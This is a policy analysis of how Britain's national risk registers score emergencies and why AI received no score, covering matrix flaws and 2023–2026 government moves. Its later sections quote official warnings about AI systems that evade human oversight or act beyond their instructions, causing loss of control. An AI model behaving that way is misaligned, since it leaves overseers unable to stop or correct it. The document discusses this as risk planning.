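# Artificial intelligence in national risk registers and national security risk assessments

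## How Britain scored national risks before AI was listed, 2008 to 2022

A national risk register is a government's list of the most serious emergencies that could strike the country, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Officials, emergency services and companies use it to decide what to prepare for. Several governments have recently had to decide whether and where artificial intelligence (AI) belongs on such a list. The United Kingdom named AI in its register in 2023 but gave it no score, in large part because officials had developed their method for floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics.

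Britain keeps a classified and a public list of national risks. Officials began the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) in the early 2000s, and the public National Risk Register (NRR) first appeared in 2008. The public version used to disclose much less than the classified one. The House of Lords select committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) reported about 130 risks in the 2019 NSRA, while the December 2020 register had 38. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment. It covers 89 risks and omits details only where national security or commercial confidentiality requires.

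The main users are emergency planners. England has 38 local resilience forums, in which the police, fire services, councils, the health service and bodies such as the Environment Agency plan together. The forums receive the less secret version of the NSRA and use it to write registers for their own areas. Businesses and charities can use the public register, but ordinary citizens are hardly expected to. Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible, told the House of Lords committee that "Nobody here is expecting people to go and rummage through GOV.UK".

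Officials look across all the scenarios for consequences that recur, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and build general capabilities to deal with them whatever the cause. The list is not meant to be complete, and the country could still be partly prepared for a danger missing from it. But only a listed risk has a department accountable for it and a worked scenario to plan against.

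### How a risk gets its score

The UK Government's 2023 register contains the fullest public account of the method, as officials applied it in the assessment they finished in autumn 2022. First, the risk owner, which is the department responsible for assessing and planning for a risk, consults experts and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible form of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The House of Lords committee called this a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. The choice of scenario strongly affects the score, because officials score the scenario rather than the risk in general.

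The pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill, and it leaves out any benefit from changes in behaviour or government measures. Of those with symptoms, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. That means about 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths.

The owner next estimates the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. For non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, the period is five years and the estimate rests on data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, the period is two years and there are fewer past events to count. Assessors assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into one percentage using a standard scale of probability terms from the intelligence profession. At low probabilities,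 the scale is coarser than the register needs, because its lowest term, "remote chance", covers everything up to 5%, a range that the register splits into three bands.

Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour (including outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. Assessors score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one number. The likelihood bands and two of the impact indicators are as follows.

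| Score | Chance of the scenario in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the NSRA is fairly unlikely. The House of Lords committee described each step up the scale as a tenfold increase, but the published bands rise about fivefold with each step.

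Experts from inside and outside government then challenge the draft, and officials plot each risk as a dot on a matrix, with lines around it to show how unsure they are. The drought scenario, a typical entry, has three dry winters in a row and severe shortages across much of southern and eastern England. It scores 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood. Storms have the same impact score but a likelihood of 4. The pandemic is in the top impact row.

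That top row has no upper limit, so a scenario with 1,100 deaths and one with 840,000 both score 5 for deaths. The two time periods also make likelihood scores less comparable. The UK Government puts malicious and non-malicious risks on one matrix to allow "like-for-like comparison", but an attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, even though it would have nearly a 10% chance over five years, and score 4, if the danger stayed constant.

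### COVID-19 and the influenza scenario

Pandemic influenza had been in the top tier of national security risks since 2010. Figures collected by the House of Lords committee show that part of the problem with the register's assessment of pandemics was how it divided the subject. The 2017 edition had one entry for pandemic influenza, which it estimated could make up to half the population ill and cause between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. It had another for emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, which it estimated could make several thousand people ill and cause up to 100 deaths. Both scored 4 out of 5 for likelihood. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths caused by COVID-19.

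Britain had based its pandemic preparations on the influenza entry. Roger Hargreaves directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment. He told the committee of an "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, described this focus as "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu".

The UK Government defended this assumption in the 2023 register, arguing that any new disease that spreads through the air is likely to behave much like influenza, so plans for one should overlap considerably with plans for the other. This holds up on scale, since a plan for 750,000 deaths is large enough to cover COVID-19, but the argument looks weaker on the choice of measures. In 2016 officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. They drew lessons about quarantine, protective equipment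 and community sampling, many of them relevant again in 2020.

A better scenario would not have been enough, because a high place on the matrix did not always lead to the preparation it was meant to prompt. Another exercise in 2016, Cygnus, simulated an influenza pandemic, which the register had ranked high. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. The House of Lords committee found that the government had still not implemented the exercise's central lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

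For the 2022 assessment, officials replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic one. They also added an impact indicator for the government's ability to deliver services and updated others, including the one for disruption to education. However, a passage in the 2023 pandemic entry still describes the scenario as "based on an influenza-like illness".

### The case against the matrix

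The Lords committee was one of two outside bodies to examine the method during the pandemic. The other was the Royal Academy of Engineering, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021. The academy's report, *Building resilience*, draws on consultations with more than 130 people and organisations that produce or use the NSRA, and makes 13 recommendations.

Both objected that the 2019 assessment covered only risks that could arise within two years. Hargreaves defended this limit before the House of Lords committee, saying that a longer view brings more uncertainty. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, told the committee that a risk can move from unlikely to likely quickly, and that assessors should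 examine this "velocity" as well as the risk itself. The committee, which had taken evidence on AI as one of its case studies, agreed that a uniform two-year period leaves assessments of fast-changing risks out of date.

The more serious criticism was of the likelihood estimates, which the committee noted can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for malicious risks. A factor of ten is wider than a whole band on the published scale. The committee concluded that the matrix might mislead its users and give them false confidence. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly said that assessors can trust the numbers for floods, which happen often, but should trust them far less for attacks or for events that have never occurred. It wanted decisions to be based mainly on impact and preparedness, and proposed trying out a matrix with preparedness in place of likelihood. That would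 suit a new risk with no history, but it would also remove the estimates that, though poor, help explain why one imaginable catastrophe deserves money before another.

Impact scores also drew criticism. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that averaging scores across such different dimensions produced a meaningless number. A risk that devastates one area of life but spares the others gets a middling score. Other witnesses criticised the habit of assessing each risk in isolation. In one set of tests on the electricity system, 40% of the failures brought down other infrastructure that depended on it.

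One alternative came from Ortwin Renn, a German risk scholar who groups risks by how a government must manage them and names the groups after figures in Greek myth. "Pythia" covers risks whose size and likelihood are both highly uncertain, and "Cassandra" covers those that are likely and severe but cause harm so slowly that people worry too little. The committee wanted the NSRA to adopt the grouping, perhaps with plainer names.

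The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted several changes to the NSRA. Officials would write multiple scenarios for a risk when its consequences differed enough to need different responses. They would look up to five years ahead where possible, but only two for malicious risks, because the uncertainty beyond that was unacceptable. They would also update the NSRA continuously instead of every two years, and the UK Government (2023) reported that this change had been made by December of that year. Ministers promised only "due consideration" of Renn's classes and kept the likelihood-impact matrix.

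The longer period can move a risk into a higher likelihood band between editions even if the risk itself hasn't changed. The 2020 matrix, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reprints, had the same five bands but applied them to a single year. An event with a 0.5% chance in one year has about a 2.5% chance over five, which puts it one band higher.

### Why chronic risks came out

Until 2022 the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) included both acute and chronic risks, and officials scored them on the same scales. An acute risk is a discrete event, such as a wildfire or a terrorist attack, that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that gradually weakens the economy, the community, the way of life or national security.

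The scoring gave odd results for continuing harms. The 2020 matrix put antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of infections to survive treatment, in the middle impact row, where the guide figure for deaths was roughly 41 to 200. The UK Government's 2023 estimate was 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. The matrix put three entries for serious and organised crime one row lower, where the guide figure for cost was £10 million to £100 million, but the estimated cost of such crime was at least £37 billion a year. Each row combines several kinds of harm, and the guide figures are not strict tests. Even so, gaps this wide suggest that a scale designed for single events understates harm that continues year after year.

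The Royal Academy of Engineering had found that assessors struggle to define a reasonable worst-case scenario for a chronic risk, and then to measure the scenario's impact, because such a scenario needs an event and a chronic risk typically has none. Local planners also found chronic risks confusing. The Academy recommended that the NSRA concentrate on acute risks and that a "separate but linked" process handle chronic ones. The House of Lords committee preferred to keep chronic risks in the NSRA and add a 15-year assessment for each.

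In March 2022 the UK Government told the committee that it planned to keep chronic risks "within the NSRA" but assess them separately, with their own method. However, the assessment that officials completed that autumn contained no chronic risks. The government explained in the 2023 register that leaving them out was more useful to emergency planners, who need discrete events to prepare for, whereas chronic risks usually call for long-term policy. This reason did not imply that either kind of risk was worse. Removing chronic risks was a sensible way to avoid the scoring problem, but the government was still setting up its new process for them when the 2023 register came out.

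AI was not among the 38 risks on the 2020 matrix, so it had no score. The closest risks were cyber attacks and the undermining of the democratic process, and the latter was in the lowest impact row. In 2023 the UK Government listed AI among chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", but if AI appeared in the 2020 edition, it can only have been in the text.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the 2023 register on the whole but warned that removing chronic risks made it important to assess them promptly and thoroughly. It wanted the assessment to look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks. The government published its first dedicated assessment of chronic risks, the *Chronic risks analysis*, on 8 July 2025, nearly three years after it had finished an NSRA that left them out.

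## 2023: AI is named as a long-term risk but given no score

The UK Government's new register, published on 3 August 2023, mentioned AI in three places, but not among the 89 scored risks. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI bring opportunities "but also a number of risks". The pages on chronic risks included a few sentences on AI and, two pages later, a short box about it, after boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance, and serious and organised crime.

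In a few sentences on AI, officials wrote that it could increase misinformation and disinformation and, "if handled improperly", reduce economic competitiveness. They described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute risks", but neither example is an emergency with a clear beginning and end. They were more definite about two other chronic risks. Climate change makes the weather behind floods and wildfires more frequent, and antimicrobial resistance could make a pandemic deadlier because more patients would die of secondary bacterial infections. Officials did not similarly link AI to any of the scored emergencies.

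The box mentions faster progress in pharmaceuticals and "a range of potential risks", without naming any of the risks. Most of it covers government policy: a Foundation Models Taskforce, the first global summit on AI safety, the 2021 National AI Strategy, and a "central risk function" to identify and monitor AI risks, which ministers had promised in a 2023 white paper. It has no measure of harm, although the other three boxes each contain a measurement, such as 1.2°C of warming or 7,600 deaths a year.

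Some press reports made AI's listing sound much weightier than it was. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, said the government had "officially classed" AI as a security threat for the first time. Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* described AI as a persistent threat to the nation's safety, security and critical systems. That wording resembles the government's threshold for the 89 scored risks, but officials never applied that threshold to AI. AlterNet listed AI with nuclear miscalculation "among the gravest" threats, though only nuclear miscalculation had a score. Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023) was more careful and separated the 89 scored risks from the four chronic ones.

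"Officially classed" also overstates how far officials had assessed AI. The assessment behind the register dated from autumn 2022 and excluded chronic risks, and the text on AI was added later to the public document. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most of the evidence behind the scores probably predates public use of such systems.

On the day the government published the register, Tech Monitor (2023) reported that Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, had complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it. He wanted a subcommittee of the National Security Council to track the risk. By July 2026 Jones was Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and was presenting an updated register to Parliament, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). AI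 still had no score in it. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, as a threat to national security.

### Why AI is hard to place on the matrix

The government gave no reason specific to AI for withholding a score. It had removed chronic risks as a group, and it classed AI as one of them. But AI would have been awkward to score anyway, as some simple hypothetical numbers show. The examples use either deaths or cost alone to set the impact score, whereas officials combine seven kinds of harm.

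A likelihood score makes sense for a single event such as a dam collapse, but not for a gradual change such as a loss of competitiveness. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud costs the country £25 million every month. It is almost certain to continue, so its likelihood score is 5, but its impact score depends on how much of the fraud the assessor treats as one event. The impact score is 2 for a month of fraud, 3 for a year (£300 million) and 4 for five years (£1.5 billion).

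Some AI harms would be events, such as an accident that kills thousands of people, but experts disagree about how likely they are. In the same month as the register came out, researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). It said that AI experts did not agree on which risks deserved priority, unlike experts in climate science, most of whom agree on the most important risks even if they differ on what to do. The paper offered policymakers a framework based on the stages of an AI system's life and did not try to quantify the risks or compare them with one another.

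If one expert puts an event's probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, their estimates fall in likelihood bands 1 and 4, and the combined score depends on how officials average them. The ordinary mean is about 5%, just inside band 4. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by large multiples, is 1%, on the border between bands 2 and 3. The rule that a scenario must leave out "highly unlikely variations" causes a similar problem, because a sceptic would leave out an AI catastrophe while a pessimist would base the scenario on it.

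The top impact row has no upper limit, which matters more for AI than for most subjects because the feared outcomes differ so much in size. The table compares three hypothetical accidents. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by the chance of the accident.

| Accident | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 2,000 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
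| B | 0.5% | 2,000,000 | 2 | 5 | 10,000 |
| C | 4% | 2,000 | 3 | 5 | 80 |

A and B are in the same cell, though B is a thousand times worse. C is to the right of both, so someone reading the matrix would rank C above B, which has 125 times as many expected deaths as C.

A fast-changing risk is even harder to score, because the score depends heavily on how far ahead the assessor looks. Suppose that the chance of some AI disaster is 0.1% this year and doubles every year. The chance is about 0.3% over two years, which scores 2, and about 3.1% over five years, which scores 3. Over ten years it is about 72%, far into the top band. Nobody knows whether any AI risk grows like this, and a risk can also shrink as safeguards improve. But if one does, an assessor who looks five years ahead will rate the disaster as fairly unlikely a few years before it becomes probable. The UK government has looked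 further ahead in the past. Its *Fact Sheet 2*, on the 2010 NSRA, described extending the approach of an earlier assessment to 20 years.

The choice between two and five years depends on whether officials call a risk malicious, and loss of control does not fit either category well. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. It might begin with an accident or with someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system. If officials had treated it as an accident in 2023, they would have had no data, because no national emergency of this kind had happened. If they had treated it as an attack, they would have had to judge the attacker's intent, and experts dispute whether an AI system has intentions. For the doubling risk above, the category would also determine the score, which would be 2 if officials called the risk malicious and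 3 if they did not.

Much of the danger from AI may not need its own entry, because it comes from AI making existing dangers worse. In an assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and so raise the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. On the government's standard scale, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%. Even so, a cyber attack's position in the risk matrix might not change. If AI quadrupled the chance of a serious attack from 6% to 24%, the likelihood score would still be 4. A further rise to 26% would move the score to 5.

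For secrecy, the government plotted cyber attacks on infrastructure as one entry at the average of their scores, which hides further changes in the individual scores. If seven kinds of attack each scored 3 for likelihood and AI pushed one of them to 5, the average would rise only to about 3.3. The group's average impact score was 3, or moderate, but ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that officials rated an attack causing total failure of the national electricity system as catastrophic.

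The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places cyber attacks in the same cell of the risk matrix as in 2023, with a moderate impact and a 5–25% chance. Better defences may have offset better attacks, or the risk may have risen a long way within its band, but the published matrix is too coarse to show which. Departments must now provide evidence, at every update, of how AI and other chronic risks worsen the acute risks they are responsible for.

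### The mathematical limits of risk matrices

Several of these problems would arise with any subject. The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), which examines the effects of sorting continuous quantities into a few categories. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, as with accidents A and B, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. On the British bands, a 1.1% chance of 210 deaths sits one row above a 4.9% chance of 190 deaths, although the expected deaths are about 2 and 9.

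*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox that is similar to the difference between acute and chronic risks. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the second would arguably get the higher rating because each spill is more serious. But the first leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

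Cox found that when common hazards are mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. The British register as a whole shows little sign of this pattern. Its likelihood scores average 2.4 in the catastrophic row, 3.0 in the row below and 2.9 in the one below that. A matrix containing only AI risks would probably be more prone to this problem, because small failures and frauds are common while the catastrophes people fear have not happened.

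These limits are a reason to distrust fine comparisons between any two entries, but they do not explain why floods should have a score and AI should not. The 2023 register also depends less heavily on the matrix than some of the systems Cox criticised, which convert each cell into a priority level. Still, the scores are meant to influence priorities. *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment* (Blagden, 2018) described the purpose of the public NSRA as identifying and prioritising security risks for the next five years by likelihood and impact.

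Krisper would replace matrices with ranges of actual numbers. This can help with AI even though the numbers are so uncertain. If experts put the chance of an accident that would kill two million people anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, expected deaths range from 2,000 to 200,000. An accident that would kill 2,000 people has only 500 expected deaths even at a 25% chance. The first accident therefore ranks higher whichever expert is right, whereas on the matrix the lowest estimate would put it in the far left column. But anyone who imagines a large enough death toll could then use a guess to rank a risk above every ordinary emergency. Requiring a "reasonable" worst case is a crude but probably necessary protection against this.

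### Whether officials should have scored AI anyway

The best argument for the government's choice is its stated reason for removing all chronic risks, which is that the register is for people who plan for emergencies. A council's emergency planner can do little about national competitiveness but can prepare for a power cut, and a hospital needs the same generators whether or not the attackers used AI. Because British plans are built around such common consequences, leaving out one cause matters less than it would if every danger had its own plan. An invented score could also have done harm by making a guess look as reliable as the estimate for river flooding.

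Uncertainty is a weaker reason for leaving AI unscored. The lines around each dot on the matrix show uncertainty, which partly addresses the criticism that the matrix is falsely precise. Officials could therefore have plotted an AI scenario with a very long line. A line from band 1 to band 4 would have given planners little information about likelihood, but it would have accurately shown the extent of the disagreement.

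Officials also scored an event that had never happened. One of the 89 risks is nuclear miscalculation, in which a state launches a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes that an attack is imminent. The scenario is a limited nuclear war between two foreign countries, which leads to famine, higher food prices in Britain and possibly large-scale migration. The government gave it 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, meaning a chance of 5–25%. By 2026 it had lowered the likelihood to 1–5%, though the entry now also excludes wars involving Britain's allies, which may explain some of the fall.

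The comparison is limited because analysts of nuclear war know roughly how many weapons exist and who commands them, and can study decades of crises and false alarms, while AI analysts in 2023 had much less information. But the nuclear example still shows that officials can score a risk without a record of past cases, so the lack of such a record does not justify giving AI no score.

The register gives AI neither a score nor a scenario. It could have included a scenario without a score, as it does for an attack on a NATO member and a conventional attack on the UK, where it also describes the consequences. A scenario would probably have been more useful to planners than a score. "AI" was also too broad to score. The register has entries for a national power failure and the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory, not for electricity or biology in general. Officials could likewise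 have described one or two specific AI emergencies, such as the sudden failure of an AI system on which many hospitals depend.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a similar complaint in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. It welcomed the planned central risk function but objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the government acknowledged that AI posed both acute and chronic risks. Its examples of acute harm were accidents and cyber attacks made worse by AI, and misinformation, which the government had already mentioned among the chronic risks. The think tank wanted extreme risks to be assessed over 15 to 25 years. This would address the short time window but not the disagreement among experts, which would probably widen over a longer period.

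Its other proposal, that officials assess vulnerability as well as likelihood for acute risks, might help more with that disagreement. The assessment would include how well existing protections work, what crisis plans exist and how quickly a risk could develop. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, describes a version that replaces likelihood with vulnerability. Two experts who differ a hundredfold on the chance of an AI failure might still agree on whether hospitals could keep working during one.

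Later work shows that specialists can put AI on a matrix if they define the scenarios narrowly enough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a method in which assessors give each scenario a severity and a likelihood, consider how harm might spread or grow, and record their reasons. The likelihoods are still judgements, but other people can inspect and challenge them. British ministers have been slower to take this step. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis responded to a question about including loss-of-control scenarios in the next register. He replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the government kept all its risks under review, and pointed to AI's existing place among the chronic ones.

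## 2024 to 2026: separate AI assessments and the question of loss of control

In the same answer, Jarvis told Parliament that loss-of-control scenarios were already in the AI Risk Register, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept separately from the National Risk Register (NRR). After 2023 the government did most of its AI assessment outside the list of scored emergencies.

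### DSIT's AI Risk Register

In autumn 2023 DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, told Parliament in September 2024 that the team keeps a register of individual AI risks that could affect national security, the economy and society.

The team also finds an owner for each risk, usually in another part of government. Saqib Bhatti, a minister in the previous government, said in February 2024 that DSIT would handle only the measures that cut across departments. An MP asked whether DSIT had a deadline for acting once a risk was on the register. Bhatti gave none, replying that the right plan depended on the risk and that DSIT was often not the lead department. Other departments provide some of the team's information, and the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages them to log their AI risks and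 share the logs with the team.

The Conservative government promised to publish the register. HTN's *Government shares plans for regulatory work around AI* (2024) reported that ministers would first consult on it that spring, to check that it covered the full range of risks. Regulators, departments and outside groups would then have a "single source of truth". When an MP asked how many risks the register contained, the department gave no number but said that publication would "commence from Spring 2024", according to the answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament.

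Labour won the general election that July. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new government still intended to introduce the register, and when. Lord Vallance, then science minister, answered that it had existed since 2023 and that ministers were "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. He gave no date, and the government does not appear to have published a version of the register by December 2026.

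A frank account of how people could misuse AI might help some of them do it, which is a reason to keep the AI Risk Register private. But the government could publish an edited version, as it already does with the classified assessment behind the NRR. Without even a summary, outsiders can't tell how many risks the register contains, whether officials score them, or which department is responsible for each.

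### AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA), published in July 2025, has four pages on AI, compared with a short box in the 2023 register. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. They did not score any of the 26 risks. The UK Government explained that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. Most of these risks are already doing harm and affect many parts of society at once.

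Officials instead described the present state of each risk, how it might develop and what else it could affect. They began by reviewing the literature and asking academics and other departments to challenge their findings. They then used existing government scenarios to look ahead. Where there were none, they held futures workshops, in which participants worked out several ways a risk could unfold. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

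The CRA includes instructions for companies and public bodies that want to run a similar exercise. Participants choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios that combine them. They keep the most challenging scenario, trace its consequences up to 20 years ahead, and decide what their organisation should change. One example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. In it, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and many firms remain exposed because they can't hire enough skilled people to defend their systems.

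A firm can use this scenario without knowing its probability, for instance to discover that its defence plan depends on people it may be unable to recruit. But the method gives ministers little help in setting priorities. Plant pests have an entry in the same format as AI, and the CRA does not indicate which deserves more money. The method may also draw participants away from extreme outcomes. Under the instructions, organisers should not reject ideas as too improbable at first, but the instructions also warn against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and suggest asking about the upside of a bleak scenario. This advice is reasonable for most business planning, but the AI outcomes that most worry some specialists are extreme.

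The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. The harms include biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, the production of child sexual abuse material, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training data to distort a model's output. Officials also considered the effect on public finances, since automation could leave fewer people in work and paying income tax. They listed repetitive jobs in finance and insurance as a vulnerability, along with how easily new attackers could use AI in cyber attacks.

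The mitigations are much thinner. Officials gave three organisations as examples: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and advises governments; the NHS AI Lab; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024. None of the descriptions includes an emergency plan.

A diagram links AI to seven other risks, two of them acute. Attackers could use AI to carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. Frontier AI could also help someone design a biological weapon, which would worsen the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Officials drew no such links to scored emergencies in 2023.

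In nearly all these examples, people misuse AI or adopt it with harmful side effects. The entry does not discuss loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning that rapid advances could outpace safety measures, and the longer-term uncertainties it lists are job losses and an arms race between countries. The omission may be partly due to old evidence. Eight of the entry's 14 footnotes cite work from 2023 or earlier, and its examples of what AI can do include passing exams and making images from text prompts. But old evidence can't fully explain the omission, because people have discussed loss of control since the early days of computer science, as the House of Lords Library notes.

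The entry will probably become outdated sooner than most others. Officials call the CRA a snapshot and plan to publish a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. They also state that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which is 8- to 16-fold growth a year. If that rate held and the next edition came four years after this one, computing power would have grown at least 4,000-fold in between.

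### What changed in the 2025 and 2026 registers

Officials can revise acute risks much more often, because a continuous process has replaced the two-year cycle and lets them update any entry in the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) when they have better evidence or circumstances change. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) contained the first set of these updates, though the public list still had 89 risks that November. AI changes faster than most of the emergencies in the NSRA, but officials put it in the document they revise less often.

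The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, lists 95 risks. The Cabinet Office reported seven additions and one removal, disruption to Russian gas supplies. Most of the additions concern digital systems, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office announced these cyber risks "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

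Two other new entries, national disruption to data infrastructure and "digital resilience failure", cover failures without an attacker. Officials based the second on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. On the UK government's 2026 matrix, both score 4 for impact, one row above the combined entry for cyber attacks, and have a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. In the 2023 guide figures, an impact of 4 means 201 to 1,000 deaths, or costs in the billions of pounds.

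In making several of the changes, officials drew on real incidents, including the CrowdStrike outage, reported attacks on the water sector, and the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal. Real cases make a scenario easier to write and defend. Officials don't always require a precedent, as the entry for nuclear miscalculation shows, but if they usually wait for one, they will tend to add new kinds of risk late. A delay in adding loss of control could be harmful because the first serious case might also be very large.

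In the 2026 guide, officials describe AI as something that makes other risks worse, for example by automating cyber attacks so that less skilled people can launch them. None of the risks they name is an event that AI itself causes. Departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, which could bring AI into dozens of entries. For most planners, this may matter more than a separate entry for AI would.

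However, the requirement has two gaps. It works only if the acute risk that AI might worsen is already on the list. It also refers to chronic risks "as set out in the Chronic Risks Analysis", whose AI entry leaves out loss of control. A department could therefore comply fully without ever considering loss of control.

### The dispute over loss of control

Some warnings about loss of control came from government agencies. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a House of Lords exchange in which a member quoted a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". In December 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that unintended behaviour by AI models could, at worst, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Another member read out that passage in a later debate, also recorded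 in Westminster Brief. Also in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, acknowledged the possibility of losing control in a written answer.

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the question that Jarvis answered in February 2026. Jarvis told him that DSIT's register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", without saying yes or no.

There is a case for leaving the subject to DSIT. Jarvis said that the NRR's scenarios were there to inform emergency preparedness. A specialist team can also follow a fast-changing technical field more closely than the officials who maintain a general list. The evidence is thin, too, as the House of Lords Library describes the routes to loss of control as theoretical and the likelihood and impact, which a risk score has to express, as uncertain. An existing scenario also covers similar damage, since hospitals and banks would face much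 the same problem if an AI system disabled several data centres as they would in the scenario for disruption to data infrastructure.

Companies and charities can't prepare from a register they haven't seen, so a private list can't replace a public one. A scenario also doesn't have to be probable to be included in the National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool and says it is not meant to predict the future.

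The argument about familiar damage also has a limit, which the government later acknowledged. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident caused by AI agents could unfold faster and spread further than the emergencies governments have prepared for. AI agents are systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Backup generators would still keep a hospital running during such an incident, but they would not stop the agents. Someone would have to find where the agents were running, cut off their access to other systems and perhaps get help from a developer in another country. These tasks need separate plans, and people who have practised them.

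AI is hard to treat only as a chronic risk under the UK government's own definitions. A major incident involving AI agents would count as an acute risk, although AI's effects on jobs and public trust would not. The government could keep AI on the chronic list and add such an incident to the acute list, much as it treats climate change as chronic and floods as acute.

### Plans for incidents involving AI agents

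On 12 October 2026 Narayan, who by then was minister for AI and attended Cabinet, told Parliament that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government began to plan for such incidents that day. Officials would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on how to establish what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people it harmed. Narayan made the announcement from the Cabinet Office, which is also responsible for the National Risk Register.

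Narayan spoke of establishing "a specialist capability" to respond to major incidents, but the plans were still in development. He gave no completion date, did not say who would lead the response to an incident, and did not mention the NRR. Officials will need at least one worked scenario to test any plan, so they may end up writing much of what a register entry would require.

Ministers were also considering changes to the rules under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. They wanted the rules to deal better with loss of control, perhaps by requiring operators to report near misses.

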